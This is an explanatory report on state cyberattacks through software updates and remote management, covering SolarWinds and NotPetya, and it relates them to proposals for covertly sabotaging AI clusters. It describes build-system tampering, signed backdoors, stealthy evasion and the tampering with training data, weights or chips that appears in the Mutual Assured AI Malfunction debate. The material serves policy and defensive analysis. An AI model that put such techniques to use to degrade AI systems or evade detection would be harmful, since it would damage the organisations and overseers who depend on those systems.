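# State attacks through software updates and remote management, and what they show about sabotage of AI clusters

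## What are update and remote-management channels, and why do states attack them?

An update channel is the route by which a vendor's new code reaches customers' machines, from build and signing to download and installation. Software and hardware vendors use it to send corrections throughout a machine's working life. A remote-management channel lets an organisation's staff or an outside contractor control machines from a distance, often thousands at a time. Customers let both channels through the defences that keep strangers out.

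A supply-chain compromise is an attack that reaches its targets by corrupting a product or service they already trust. The Atlantic Council's *Software Supply Chain Security* (2023), a public dataset from a Washington think tank, lists 168 such attacks on software, up from 82 in the first edition in 2020. It also lists 82 disclosures of weaknesses that attackers could have used. Criminals carried out some of the attacks for money, and governments carried out others. Governments have used these channels to spy on foreign ministries and companies and, in a few cases, to destroy data.

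### The path of an ordinary update

Drivers are a good example because nearly every computer has dozens. Microsoft's *What is a driver?* defines a driver as a component that lets the operating system and a device communicate. When a program needs data from a network card, it sends a request to the operating system, which passes it to the driver to fetch the data from the card. Suppose the card's maker finds a fault in the driver and issues a corrected version for Windows PCs.

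The maker's programmers first change the source code, the human-readable text of the program, in a shared store that keeps every version. Anyone who later runs the driver trusts that these programmers are honest, that a colleague reviewed the change, and that nobody altered the text afterwards. SLSA's *Supply chain threats*, part of an industry framework for protecting software, gives a real example of failure at each link in the chain. At SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, a contractor with legitimate access slipped in a change that redirected money to the contractor. Attackers also broke into the server that held the source code of PHP, a widely used programming language, and inserted two malicious changes.

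A build system, the set of computers that turns a vendor's source code into the program it ships, then produces the driver. It usually pulls in components that other people wrote, so the customer is also trusting those people and their build systems. An attacker who gained control of event-stream, a small and innocuous component, published a malicious version of it without changing the source code to match. The build step is attractive to attackers because hardly anyone can check that the program customers run matches the source code that reviewers read. SLSA describes tracing software securely back to its source as "difficult, if not impossible" for most programs today. The attackers who corrupted SolarWinds Orion, a network-monitoring product, did so during the build step.

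The next step is code signing, which attaches a cryptographic mark showing that a file came from the holder of a vendor's key and has not changed since it was signed. *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018) divides the work into roles. A developer submits finished code. A signer, who may belong to the same company, checks that the developer has authority to submit it and marks it with a private key that nobody else should hold. A verifier on the customer's machine, often part of the operating system, checks the mark with a matching public key. The verifier usually identifies the key's owner from a certificate issued by a certification authority, a body that confirms the signer's identity. It accepts only certificates that trace back to a list already stored on the machine. Microsoft signs the network-card driver after testing it for compatibility.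 Windows trusts packages with Microsoft's release signature by default, according to the company's *Safe deployment best practices for drivers*.

A signature therefore shows where a file came from and whether anyone has tampered with it since, but not whether the code is harmless. ODNI's *Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2023), a briefing from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, points out that attackers can steal the signing keys or corrupt the program before the vendor signs it, in which case the malicious code carries the vendor's own signature. Attackers can also exploit weak cryptography. The makers of Flame, a spying toolkit that infected computers across the Middle East, particularly in Iran, used a mathematical attack to forge Microsoft certificates. According to the Atlantic Council's *Deep impact*, a survey of state attacks on software supply chains, the forgery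 let Flame pass as a Microsoft update and spread to hundreds of machines.

The signed driver now goes to Windows Update, Microsoft's distribution service. Froimovici (2021), in *Deployment service for driver updates public preview coming soon*, explains how it reaches the right computers. Each PC that scans for updates sends the service its model, the identifiers of its hardware parts, and a list of the drivers it already has. The service finds the drivers that fit, ranks them by version and date, and offers the best one if it ranks above the PC's current driver. The card's maker decides whether the PC gets the driver automatically, usually at a daily scan, or only when a user asks. At this stage the customer trusts the servers that hold the file and the accounts that can change it. At Codecov, which makes software-testing tools, an attacker used leaked credentials to replace a file that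 customers downloaded with a malicious one.

Microsoft releases a new driver gradually and monitors it for 30 days, stopping the release at the first sign of trouble. Monitoring can continue after the driver is available to all eligible machines. Microsoft's *Gradual rollout* charts three sample drivers that became available to all of them after 1, 9 and 15 days. The system is a sensible guard against bad engineering, since it relies on signals such as crashes and failed installations. A malicious driver that caused no such faults would probably pass.

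Finally, the PC checks the signature and installs the driver. Some drivers run with the limited rights of an ordinary program, but many run in the operating system's kernel mode, where code can reach data that ordinary programs cannot. By this point the customer has accepted the work of every person and machine earlier in the chain, generally without inspecting any of it.

### Firmware, management controllers and remote access

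Firmware sits beneath the drivers. It is software stored on a device's own chips that runs beneath or before the operating system, such as the code that starts a laptop before Windows appears. It stays in place when the power goes off, as NIST's *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018) notes, and almost every electronic device contains some. On Windows machines, it can be delivered by the same route as the driver, but a corrupted copy can do more damage. Regenscheid's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* warns that a successful attack could leave a system unusable, perhaps permanently, or until the original manufacturer reprograms it.

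Large servers usually get their firmware less automatically. NVIDIA's *About Firmware Updates* covers two of the company's AI servers, the DGX H100 and H200. The AI chips, the switch chips that connect them and several parts of the motherboard all take updates. The operator downloads a package from NVIDIA's support portal and applies it to one machine or a list of them. The operator can therefore wait or try the update on a few machines first, but has little means of telling a corrupted package from a good one if the vendor itself signed it.

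One route for applying such updates is the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on a server's motherboard that lets staff control the server remotely, even when the server is switched off. A technician might use one to restart a frozen server on the other side of the country. CISA (2023), the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, describes BMCs as trusted components that work separately from the operating system, and says that their owners often overlook basic protections such as strong passwords and firmware updates. In a joint release, the NSA (2023) said an intruder could use a BMC to switch off security features, alter data on attached disks, and spread implants or disruptive instructions across a network. An implant is malicious code left in a system to give lasting access or to act later. Security software that runs inside the operating system may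 detect none of this, since the BMC does not depend on that system.

A remote-management tool is software that lets an administrator configure, update or erase many machines from one console. In Microsoft's Intune, for example, an administrator can use the portal to browse driver updates that fit the organisation's computers, approve some and schedule them. An attacker who takes over such a console may not need malicious code, because the tool's normal commands can already erase or reconfigure the machines.

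Vendor support access is the most informal of these arrangements. When a hospital's storage system develops a fault, for example, an engineer at the manufacturer logs in to look at it. CISA's *Defending Against Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2021) distinguishes the abuse of such access from tampering with software. In what it calls a trusted relationship attack, the intruder breaks into a less secure outside organisation and uses that organisation's existing connection to the target, without needing to corrupt a product. The distinction can be unclear in practice. In the Kwampirs campaign of 2020, which the Atlantic Council attributes only weakly to Iran, suppliers to the energy industry unknowingly installed infected devices on their customers' networks.

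### Why these channels attract states

States attack update and remote-management channels mainly because an intelligence service that wants to enter a hundred well-guarded networks can attack one supplier they all use instead of attacking each network. ODNI suggests that better security elsewhere has made attacking suppliers more appealing, because many software makers protect their development and distribution systems less well than their customers protect their networks.

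These channels also give attackers unusually good access. CISA observes that antivirus, IT-management and remote-access products need high privileges to work, that many other products ask for more than they need, and that customers tend to accept the default. Such products often run on every machine in a network, including the servers that control who may log in. They also communicate constantly with their vendor, so traffic between the two looks normal. An attacker who loses its foothold in a customer's network can come back through the vendor. It can also act less conspicuously by withholding a security update from chosen customers, which leaves them vulnerable to another kind of attack.

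States have behaved as this reasoning would predict. The Atlantic Council linked 27 software supply-chain attacks to states, eleven of them to China, the most of any country. Eight of those eleven spread through hijacked updates. In one, Kingslayer, attackers who were probably Chinese added malicious code to a tool for Windows administrators. The altered tool carried a valid signature, and through it they reached banks, universities, governments and military organisations. The total is a minimum because it relies on public reporting, which covers Russia, China, Iran and North Korea closely and other countries much less.

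Attacking through a vendor also has drawbacks. Corrupting the vendor's software usually takes skill and long commitment, and CISA considers such attacks difficult to carry out. The attacker also ends up inside many networks it has no interest in, and someone at any one of them may notice the intrusion.

### Reach, detectability and collateral damage

Attacks through these channels produce large and confusing numbers, so it helps to fix what the numbers count.

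Describing an attack's reach takes three figures: how many machines were exposed, meaning they could have received the malicious code; how many were infected, meaning they did receive it; and how many were exploited, meaning the attacker then did something further on them. In 2017 attackers corrupted CCleaner, a popular program for tidying up PCs. By the Atlantic Council's account, they infected more than two million computers but sent a second, stealthier program only to selected systems at 20 technology companies. The smaller figure describes the spying operation, but the larger one matters more for judging the risk of sabotage, because the attackers had code running on all the infected computers and chose to leave most of them alone.

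Detectability covers how long an attack went unseen, who noticed it, and what gave it away. The time between an attacker's entry and its discovery is called the dwell time. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) covers intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated during 2025. The median dwell time was 14 days overall and 122 days for espionage. Intruders using Brickstorm, a backdoor that hides in network equipment, went unseen for nearly 400 days in some cases, while many organisations keep their activity logs for only 90 days. The victim found the first evidence in 52% of investigations, and someone outside found it in the rest. These figures cover intrusions of every kind, not only supply-chain attacks. They also exclude operations that nobody has discovered, so the true median for careful spies is presumably higher.

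Collateral damage, meaning harm to people and organisations other than the intended target, depends on more than an attack's reach. Most CCleaner users had to do little more than remove an infected program, but NotPetya, a wiper (malicious code designed to destroy data) aimed at Ukraine in 2017, crippled companies that had no part in the conflict.

### The proposal to deter AI projects by sabotage

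These measures bear on AI because sabotage is now part of the debate about how rival powers might restrain each other. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no great power would accept a rival's sole control of AI far beyond human ability, or the risk that the rival might lose control of it. They expect states to disable any project that seeks such dominance, and argue that the threat alone should be enough to discourage the attempt. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. Their ladder of options starts with espionage, followed by covert sabotage. Insiders could tamper with training data or a model's weights (the numbers that hold what it has learned), while hackers could quietly degrade training so that the finished system performs poorly, or make AI chips fail more often. The next steps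 are open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, then physical strikes, then wider hostilities. They compare the covert options to Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium-enrichment programme, and add that training runs are unpredictable enough to hide many attacks. To keep the standoff stable, they recommend that states make the ladder clear to one another, build data centres far from cities, and open their projects to inspection.

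How well sabotage of AI clusters would work is disputed, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists its methods and their effectiveness among the open research questions. An AI cluster consists of thousands of servers with AI chips, joined by a fast network and run as one machine to train or serve models. Update and management channels are an obvious place to start studying the question, because each server has drivers, several kinds of firmware and usually a baseboard management controller (BMC), and staff manage the servers in bulk.

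The relevant past attacks were carried out by different kinds of attackers. Criminals seeking ransom carried out the attack through Kaseya, a remote-management product. The group behind the 3CX attack, which corrupted a telephone application, works for a state but also steals money. iLOBleed, an implant in server management controllers, has no confirmed author. ODNI says that the complexity of these operations often points to a government, but that it is hard to tell which agency was responsible. A criminal case can still show how far malicious code spreads through a channel and how quickly victims recover. It is poor evidence of what a government would do with the same access, because a gang that wants payment has to announce itself, while a saboteur may prefer that the attack is never discovered.

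## How did SolarWinds updates give Russian intelligence access to US agencies?

SolarWinds, a Texas software company, makes Orion, which network administrators use to monitor traffic and manage equipment. Many US federal agencies ran it. In 2020 Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, inserted a backdoor (a hidden means of remote access) into Orion updates, which SolarWinds then signed and sent to its customers. The attackers read files and email at government agencies and private companies for months before anyone worked out how they had got in.

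### From entry to the altered updates

The attackers entered SolarWinds' network as early as January 2019, according to *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. SolarWinds initially traced the first suspicious activity to September 2019, in *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* (January 2021). TechTarget's *SolarWinds confirms supply chain attack began in 2019* gave the day as 4 September. By May 2021, SolarWinds had found evidence that the attackers were inside in January 2019 or earlier. It could not say how they got in, but the most likely explanations were an unknown flaw in another company's product, password guessing, or tricking an employee.

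The attackers used those months to study the company. They had access to its email and its programmers' systems, and they moved files that SolarWinds believes contained source code for Orion and other products. They may also have taken data from its customer portal, which held customers' names and technical identifiers for their Orion servers. That information would have been useful for choosing targets, but SolarWinds could not determine what was in the files.

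The version of Orion released in October 2019 appears to contain changes that the attackers made only to test whether they could insert code. The test worked, and in February 2020 they began inserting the backdoor itself.

The attackers inserted the backdoor on SolarWinds's build system. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by a security company that helped with the investigation, describes the tool they used. It detected the start of an Orion build, replaced one source file with a version containing the backdoor, and restored the original when the build finished. Its makers tried to avoid causing errors or warnings, since SolarWinds's programmers would have investigated a failed build. The attackers never changed the company's stored source code, so a programmer who reviewed it would not have found the backdoor.

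SolarWinds then signed the finished program as usual, so the backdoor carried the company's valid signature. The American security company FireEye gave the first public account of the backdoor in *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020), which lists several altered updates signed from March to May 2020. Customers could download them from late March to early June. SolarWinds has not found the backdoor in any of its more than 70 other products.

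In June the attackers removed their code from SolarWinds's systems, presumably because they had reached enough customers and wanted to leave less evidence. Customers who had already installed an altered update still had the backdoor.

### How the backdoor stayed quiet

FireEye named the backdoor SUNBURST. It did nothing for up to two weeks after installation, so administrators who then saw strange behaviour were less likely to connect it with the update. A short trial on a test machine would also have ended before the backdoor did anything.

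SUNBURST then checked for antivirus programs and the tools analysts use to study malicious code. If it found certain ones, it stopped and tried again later, and it disabled some others. It also checked that the computer belonged to an organisation's network.

The backdoor waited until then to contact the attackers. Its first messages included the encoded name of the victim's network, so the attackers could identify the victim and decide whether to continue. One kind of reply shut the backdoor down permanently, and another opened a connection for sending it commands. The traffic resembled Orion's normal communication with SolarWinds, and the backdoor stored the information it gathered in Orion's settings files.

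In the networks that interested them, the attackers used SUNBURST to install further tools, then relied increasingly on stolen passwords and ordinary remote access. They named their servers after real machines on the victim's network and usually connected from servers in the victim's own country. Once they could log in like employees, they often deleted the backdoor. FireEye considered this some of the best operational security it had seen. Because the attackers no longer needed the backdoor, a victim could remove Orion completely and still have them in its network.

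### How many organisations did it reach?

The best-known figure, 18,000, is SolarWinds's count of customers that might have downloaded an altered update. The number infected was lower because some of them never installed it. Others installed it on servers without internet access, where the backdoor could not contact the attackers. Using a sample of records of internet address lookups, SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 100 customers had servers that communicated with the attackers. The company had an obvious interest in a low number, but it said its estimate agreed with those of the US government and outside researchers.

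In February 2021 Anne Neuberger, the White House's senior cybersecurity official, said that the attackers had compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The attackers had complete access to files and email at these organizations, according to the Associated Press report *U.S. still unraveling 'sophisticated' hack of 9 government agencies* (Fox, 2021). Two months later *Imposing Costs for Harmful Foreign Activities by the Russian Government* (2021), a White House fact sheet, reported that the SVR could "spy on or potentially disrupt" more than 16,000 computer systems.

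These figures differ mainly because they count different things. The 16,000 are computer systems, and the fact sheet describes what the SVR was able to do to them. Neuberger counted organisations that the attackers had actually broken into. SolarWinds's estimate includes only customers hacked through its own product. Neuberger's total of about 109 is slightly higher, probably because it covers the whole campaign. BloombergQuint's *The Facts and Mystery About Russia’s SolarWinds Hack* notes that CISA had evidence of break-ins by other methods.

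The number of agencies breached also doesn't show how widely each one was breached. The Justice Department counts as one agency, but the attackers got into email accounts at 27 of its US Attorneys' offices, according to a timeline by ChannelE2E, a technology news site.

The government's count of nine may be too low. GAO examined what 23 large civilian agencies had told CISA. Five reported suspicious activity, 14 reported none, and the other four gave no answer or said the question did not apply. But six of the 23 lacked the records to work out what had happened on their networks, so an agency could have reported no suspicious activity and still have had an intruder.

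GAO concluded that the attackers could have carried out "far more destructive operations", but that their main purpose was espionage. SUNBURST accepted commands to delete files, stop programs, restart the computer and install other software. Neither GAO nor the White House reported that the attackers had destroyed any data.

### Discovery and the warnings that came earlier

FireEye found the backdoor while investigating a hack of its own systems. The intruders had taken tools it uses to test its customers' defences, according to Krebs on Security (2020), the journalist Brian Krebs's news site. FireEye found the first evidence in November 2020. SolarWinds learned of the attack on 12 December, and FireEye published its findings the next day.

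By then nearly two years had passed since the attackers first entered SolarWinds, and they had been inside some customers' networks for perhaps eight months. They were discovered in large part because their victims included FireEye, and few organisations are as well equipped to trace an intrusion back to a signed update.

Several people had seen signs of the attack earlier in 2020. The Justice Department noticed suspicious traffic on its network in May but did not understand what it meant, according to Techzine's *‘Department of Justice already knew of SolarWinds hack in May 2020’*, which draws on reporting by *Wired*. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, later alleged that in the same month a government agency had warned SolarWinds that its software might be compromised. ProgramBusiness' *SEC Sues SolarWinds Over 2020 Hack Attributed to Russians*, which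 reports the allegation, does not name the agency, but the two accounts may well describe the same episode.

SolarWinds has acknowledged two customer complaints that it now believes may have been related to SUNBURST. It investigated the first with the customer and two outside security companies, but none of them found the cause. The second came in November, and SolarWinds missed the backdoor again.

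In August, staff at the NTIA, a telecommunications agency within the Commerce Department, scanned the file that contained the backdoor. Krebs on Security (2021) could not establish what, if anything, they did next.

In a more damaging allegation, the SEC said that when a customer that had been attacked asked in October whether SolarWinds had seen similar activity elsewhere, an employee said no. The employee then wrote in an internal message that he had "lied", according to a summary of the complaint by the law firm Alston & Bird (2023). If this is true, someone at SolarWinds had begun to see a pattern two months before the attack became public.

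Each of these organisations had part of the evidence, but they had no reliable way to combine it. GAO found that agencies shared information slowly and with difficulty even after the disclosure, and that some had kept more data for investigators than others.

### What it took to remove the attackers

On 13 December 2020 CISA ordered federal agencies to disconnect or switch off machines running the affected versions of Orion. This closed the original route, but the attackers still had the passwords and accounts they had acquired. Agencies with signs of further intrusion therefore had to work out how far the attackers had spread, isolate the affected networks, remove them, and rebuild the systems the attackers had touched.

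The work was still unfinished in August 2021, eight months later. Four agencies had completed CISA's instructions for evicting the attackers or were planning to, all with some departures from the guidance. Another four had finished investigating and did not have to go further. In January 2022 GAO reported that CISA had "a degree of confidence" that the attackers had left the agencies' networks, but warned that they might still have undetected access.

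There is no good public total for the cost. SolarWinds spent $3.5 million on the incident up to the end of 2020, according to *SolarWinds' News Timeline* (2021), a chronology on a personal website, but that covers less than three weeks after the disclosure. The company later paid $26 million to settle a shareholder lawsuit, without admitting wrongdoing. Neither sum includes what customers spent. The White House described their costs as unusually high and noted that most of the victims were private organisations. The thousands of customers that the attackers ignored also had work to do, because they could not assume that nobody had used the backdoor on their servers.

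SolarWinds also changed how it builds software. It now builds each program in three separate environments with different logins and compares the results. An attacker would have to make the same change in all three to avoid detection. In May 2021, partly because of the attack, President Biden ordered NIST, the federal standards agency, to write guidelines for judging the security of software suppliers. His executive order also called for a Cyber Safety Review Board, which was to review the SolarWinds case first. As of December 2021, the government had not set up the board.

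### Attribution and sanctions

The United States formally blamed the SVR on 15 April 2021, and its intelligence agencies expressed high confidence in the finding. Britain also blamed the SVR that day, according to Janes, a defence-intelligence publisher. The companies that investigated the attack were slower to name anyone. In January 2021 CrowdStrike did not link the tools to any known group, and SolarWinds said it had not independently verified who was responsible. FireEye at first tracked the attackers as a new group, but in May 2022 it merged that group with APT29, a name that security companies use for hackers whom the US government identifies as the SVR.

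There is less public evidence for who carried out the attack than for how it worked, because the government did not publish the intelligence behind its conclusion. Still, two governments and a leading security company agree on the attribution, which is more agreement than there is for many attacks of this kind.

The US government announced sanctions along with the attribution, targeting six Russian technology companies for supporting the intelligence services' hacking. It also expelled ten members of Russia's diplomatic mission in Washington, including intelligence officers, and barred American financial institutions from buying bonds newly issued by the Russian state. It is hard to say how much of this was punishment for SolarWinds, because the same package responded to election interference and the occupation of Crimea. Janes observed that official statements emphasized Russia's conduct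 in general.

The White House fact sheet also warned against relying on technology companies that store user data in Russia or depend on developers or remote support staff there. It said the government was considering whether to restrict such companies.

### The case against SolarWinds

In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of information security, Timothy Brown, accusing them of defrauding investors by exaggerating the company's security and playing down risks they knew about. The complaint alleged that the attackers had exploited weaknesses that SolarWinds and Brown knew about, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2023). It also quoted internal messages, including one that described the company's products as "riddled" with vulnerabilities.

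The SEC's SolarWinds case was its first cybersecurity case against an individual security chief. It concerned what the company told investors and how it managed its internal controls, and did not address whether a vendor is liable to customers for sending them a corrupted update.

Most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds failed in July 2024. Tannenbaum and Rudawski (2025), in *SolarWinds Dismissed*, explain that Judge Paul Engelmayer rejected the claims about the company's announcements after the attack because the SEC was judging them in hindsight, when the investigation had still been under way at the time. He also held that the legal duty to maintain accounting controls covers financial transactions, not the security of source code. He let the SEC continue only with its claims about a website statement describing how SolarWinds handled passwords and access to its systems.

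Those claims also weakened in 2025, when the SEC acknowledged that SolarWinds had followed several of the practices described in the statement, including its rules on password complexity. The two sides announced a provisional settlement in July but never completed it.

On 20 November 2025 the SEC dropped the case with prejudice, so it cannot bring the same claims again. In its dismissal notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the SEC said that it was exercising its discretion and that the decision does not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. Tannenbaum and Rudawski, partners at a law firm that advises companies on such matters, see the dismissal as part of a broader retreat from this type of case under the new administration. They caution that another court might have ruled differently on slightly different facts.

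## How did the updater of a Ukrainian tax program cause damage around the world?

The SVR ignored most of the networks that the Orion updates had opened to it. Three years earlier, Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, had used a similar route to destroy data. On 27 June 2017 it sent a wiper to businesses in Ukraine through the updater of M.E.Doc, an accounting program. Researchers called it NotPetya to distinguish it from Petya, an older piece of ransomware. NotPetya disrupted ports, factories and hospitals in countries that had no part in Russia's conflict with Ukraine.

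### M.E.Doc and its users

The Ukrainian company Intellect Service made M.E.Doc, a program that firms used to keep their accounts and exchange data with the Ukrainian tax system. Cisco Talos (2017), Cisco's security research group, reported that 80% of Ukrainian businesses used it. Foreign companies with Ukrainian offices used it too. The American drug maker Merck, for example, ran it on a server in Ukraine to send invoices and tax data to the Ukrainian government, and the server automatically checked for new versions.

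*Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), a study by three Federal Reserve economists, reports that the Ukrainian government required all vendors in the country to use M.E.Doc for tax reporting. That is hard to reconcile with an 80% share, but a company trading in Ukraine was very likely to have the program. M.E.Doc's customers were therefore already a fair list of targets for an attacker who wanted to hurt the Ukrainian economy.

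### Three corrupted updates

ESET, a Slovak security company, examined all the M.E.Doc updates released in 2017 and found a backdoor in at least three of them, dated 14 April, 15 May and 22 June. The attackers had built it into one of the program's own modules, and ESET thought they were very unlikely to have managed this without the source code.

M.E.Doc released eleven clean updates between the corrupted ones, and one of them seems to have spoiled an earlier attack. On 18 May the attackers used the backdoor to distribute different ransomware, which infected few machines. M.E.Doc had released a clean update the day before, and ESET hypothesizes that most users had probably already installed it, replacing the corrupted module. If so, the attackers could tamper with M.E.Doc's releases but did not know when the next one was coming.

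The backdoor ran whenever M.E.Doc checked for updates. It first collected EDRPOU numbers, the legal identification numbers of organisations doing business in Ukraine. One copy of the program could handle several organisations' accounts, so the backdoor took every number it found. It also took email passwords and network settings. It sent all this to M.E.Doc's real update server, hidden in what looked like routine update checks, and received commands the same way. Because the backdoor used the real server, a company watching for connections to unfamiliar servers would not have noticed it.

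The attackers therefore knew whose network each backdoor was in. They could have copied files from one company, installed more software at another, and left the rest alone. ESET described the backdoor as a tool for both espionage and sabotage, so anyone who found it before 27 June could not have told from its functions whether the attackers planned to spy or do damage.

### The release on 27 June

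Cisco sent specialists to Ukraine two days after the attack, and M.E.Doc's maker gave them access to its logs, code and engineers. The specialists found that someone had logged in to the update server on the morning of 27 June with an administrator's stolen password. The intruder changed the server's settings so that it forwarded customers' update requests to a machine the attackers controlled. The attackers could then answer those requests, even though customers' copies of M.E.Doc were still contacting the correct address.

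This arrangement lasted about three hours and twenty minutes. Cisco saw no newly infected organisations among its customers before or after that period. The attackers then restored the original settings, and that evening someone wiped the machine they had used.

The update of 22 June contained the backdoor, and the attackers sent the NotPetya wiper through it on the day of the attack. They could therefore choose the hour of the attack, and a customer who had removed the backdoor beforehand would have avoided infection by this route. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), a study of the attack for the US Department of Energy, says instead that NotPetya arrived with the June update and lay dormant for five days, but the evidence from Cisco and ESET makes this unlikely.

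NotPetya encrypted the data on each computer and demanded $300 in bitcoin. Some victims paid, but the program had no way to track the keys needed to recover their files. Cisco concluded with high confidence that the purpose was destruction.

The published investigations do not establish whether the attackers used the identification numbers to spare anyone. Ukraine's police confirmed more than 2,000 affected companies, far fewer than must have used M.E.Doc. The attackers may have been selective, but the short period of infection and some victims not reporting attacks could also explain the gap. Once NotPetya was running, the attackers could no longer control which computers it infected, because it copied itself to others regardless of who owned them. It infected Rosneft, Russia's largest oil producer, and Evraz, a Russian steel and mining company.

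The GRU gave up its access to most of Ukraine's businesses by attacking so openly. Cisco judged, with moderate confidence, that the attackers would not have given it up unless they had similar access to their most important targets or could easily get it. They may instead have valued the destruction more than the access.

### How NotPetya spread inside companies

NotPetya spread from the first infected machine in two ways. It exploited a Windows flaw with EternalBlue, a tool that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked in April 2017. It also took administrators' passwords from the memory of infected machines and used them to log in to other machines.

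Microsoft had already released a patch for the Windows flaw, but many companies had not installed it. Crosignani and colleagues explain that firms often put off such updates for fear of disrupting their other software. The stolen passwords let NotPetya infect patched machines as well, so a few unpatched computers could endanger a whole network.

Merck's lawsuit against its insurers produced the best public record of how fast NotPetya spread. According to the New Jersey Superior Court Appellate Division's *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), the corrupted updates entered Merck through its server in Ukraine. NotPetya infected about 10,000 of the company's machines within 90 seconds, about 20,000 within five minutes, and eventually more than 40,000.

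The Danish shipping company Maersk ran M.E.Doc on a server in its Ukrainian office, and an administrator had logged in to that server the day before the attack. NotPetya obtained the administrator's credentials and spread through Maersk's global network in seven minutes, according to Idaho National Laboratory. Within about an hour, it had encrypted the infected systems.

NotPetya also spread between companies. Heritage Valley Health System, which runs two hospitals in Pennsylvania, had a private network connection to Nuance, a supplier of medical dictation software. Forensic evidence described in Heritage Valley's lawsuit showed that NotPetya came in through that connection, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Judge throws out Heritage Valley Health System's lawsuit against Nuance*. Staff had to repeat laboratory tests before operations, and the hospitals sent some patients elsewhere. The judge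 dismissed the suit because the original contract protected Nuance from such claims.

Installing Microsoft's patch would have closed one of NotPetya's routes and might have slowed it, but would not have guaranteed Nuance's safety, because NotPetya also spread using stolen passwords. The HIPAA Journal's *Federal Judge Dismisses Heritage Valley Health System NotPetya Lawsuit Against Nuance Communications* overlooks this when it argues that Nuance could not have been infected if it had installed the patch.

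The updater let the attackers into many organisations in one morning, at a time they chose, without any employee opening a suspicious email. This is strong evidence that one poorly protected vendor can expose much of a country's economy. The attack is only weak evidence that an update alone can disable 40,000 machines at one company, because the updates reached Merck through a single server. Without the self-spreading code, Merck might have lost little more than that server, and Heritage Valley would probably have lost nothing. But an attacker who corrupted software that runs on every machine, such as a common driver, could reach them all without self-spreading code.

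The malware's ability to spread itself also caused most of the collateral damage. The updater alone would have harmed some foreign companies that ran M.E.Doc in Ukraine, but much of the harm would have stayed in their Ukrainian offices. How much further the damage spread depended largely on how each victim had connected its computers. WPP, a British advertising group, lost only about $15 million, partly because its systems were not fully integrated. Connections between computers would also matter in any attack on an AI cluster.

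### The losses and the $10 billion estimate

NotPetya infected systems in at least 65 countries. To measure the economic effects, Crosignani and colleagues searched company filings and news reports for listed companies outside Russia and Ukraine that the malware had hit directly. They found eight with enough data on their customers and suppliers to study.

| Company | Business | Reported cost | Main effects |
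|---|---|---|---|
| Merck | Medicines | $670 million | Interrupted manufacturing, research and sales; could not fill some vaccine orders |
| FedEx | Delivery | $400 million | Service and billing delays at its TNT Express subsidiary six weeks later |
| Maersk | Shipping | $300 million | Lost most of its computer systems; volume fell by 20% |
| Mondelez | Food | $180 million | Disrupted logistics; $84 million spent on investigation and repair |
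| Reckitt Benckiser | Consumer goods | $117 million | Halted production and shipping at several sites |
| Nuance | Speech software | $92 million | Lost its transcription service for hospitals |
| Beiersdorf | Skin care | $43 million | Lost email for days; delayed sales |
| WPP | Advertising | $15 million | Limited damage |

These costs add up to about $1.8 billion, but several are uncertain. Merck told its insurers that it had lost about $1.4 billion, according to Carrier Management (2023), an insurance trade publication. Verisk, which collects data for insurers, put the cost to FedEx at about $1 billion, compared with the company's initial figure of $300 million. Much of Beiersdorf's figure appears to be sales that it made a quarter late.

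The economists also estimated that the customers of these eight companies lost $7.3 billion in profits, four times the losses the companies themselves reported. Customers with few other suppliers suffered most. Many customers borrowed from banks to get through the disruption, which helped them maintain investment and employment. The economists found no significant effect on the eight companies' own suppliers.

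Most accounts put the worldwide cost at $10 billion. The Loop, a political science blog, calls this the US government's official estimate. But when the White House blamed Russia in February 2018, its public statement referred only to "billions of dollars in damage", according to ITPro's *NotPetya ransomware* (2018). There seems to be no published calculation behind the $10 billion, so it is hard to tell which losses it includes.

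Tom Johansmeyer, a doctoral researcher and reinsurance broker, tried to account for the $10 billion in a 2026 article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative. He could trace only $4.9 billion, including the higher figures for Merck and FedEx and up to $560 million for Ukraine. He assumed that other victims had lost little, because large listed companies would probably have had to disclose a serious loss. That reasoning is sound for listed companies but weaker for private firms, hospitals and government agencies. His sum also leaves out the $7.3 billion in profit lost by the victims' customers. Adding it would bring the total to about $12 billion, though some of that profit may have gone to competitors. The attack certainly cost several billion dollars, and $10 billion is plausible, but it is not a measured total.

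The figure for Ukraine is also weak. Johansmeyer, in *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks*, traces it to the country's finance minister, who suggested a loss of up to 0.5% of GDP as his "boldest assumption". Johansmeyer thinks the true loss could be as low as $200 million. Yet ESET estimated that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). ESET was probably counting infections. Most of the infected computers were in Ukraine, which the GRU was attacking, but most of the known financial losses were elsewhere.

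Russia's own losses are even harder to estimate. Johansmeyer suggests $245 million, assuming that the two largest Russian victims lost a fifth as much, relative to revenue, as Maersk and Merck, a fraction he admits is arbitrary. Even triple that amount would be less than 0.05% of Russia's GDP, so he argues that governments exaggerate the danger of harming themselves with such attacks. His argument depends partly on luck, because Rosneft kept its oil flowing, and an infection that stopped production could have been much more expensive.

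### How Maersk recovered

Maersk carries about a fifth of the world's trade. NotPetya disrupted 17 of its port terminals. Cranes and entry gates stopped working properly, and some staff had to use paper documents. The company still handled about 80% of its normal volume, largely by hand.

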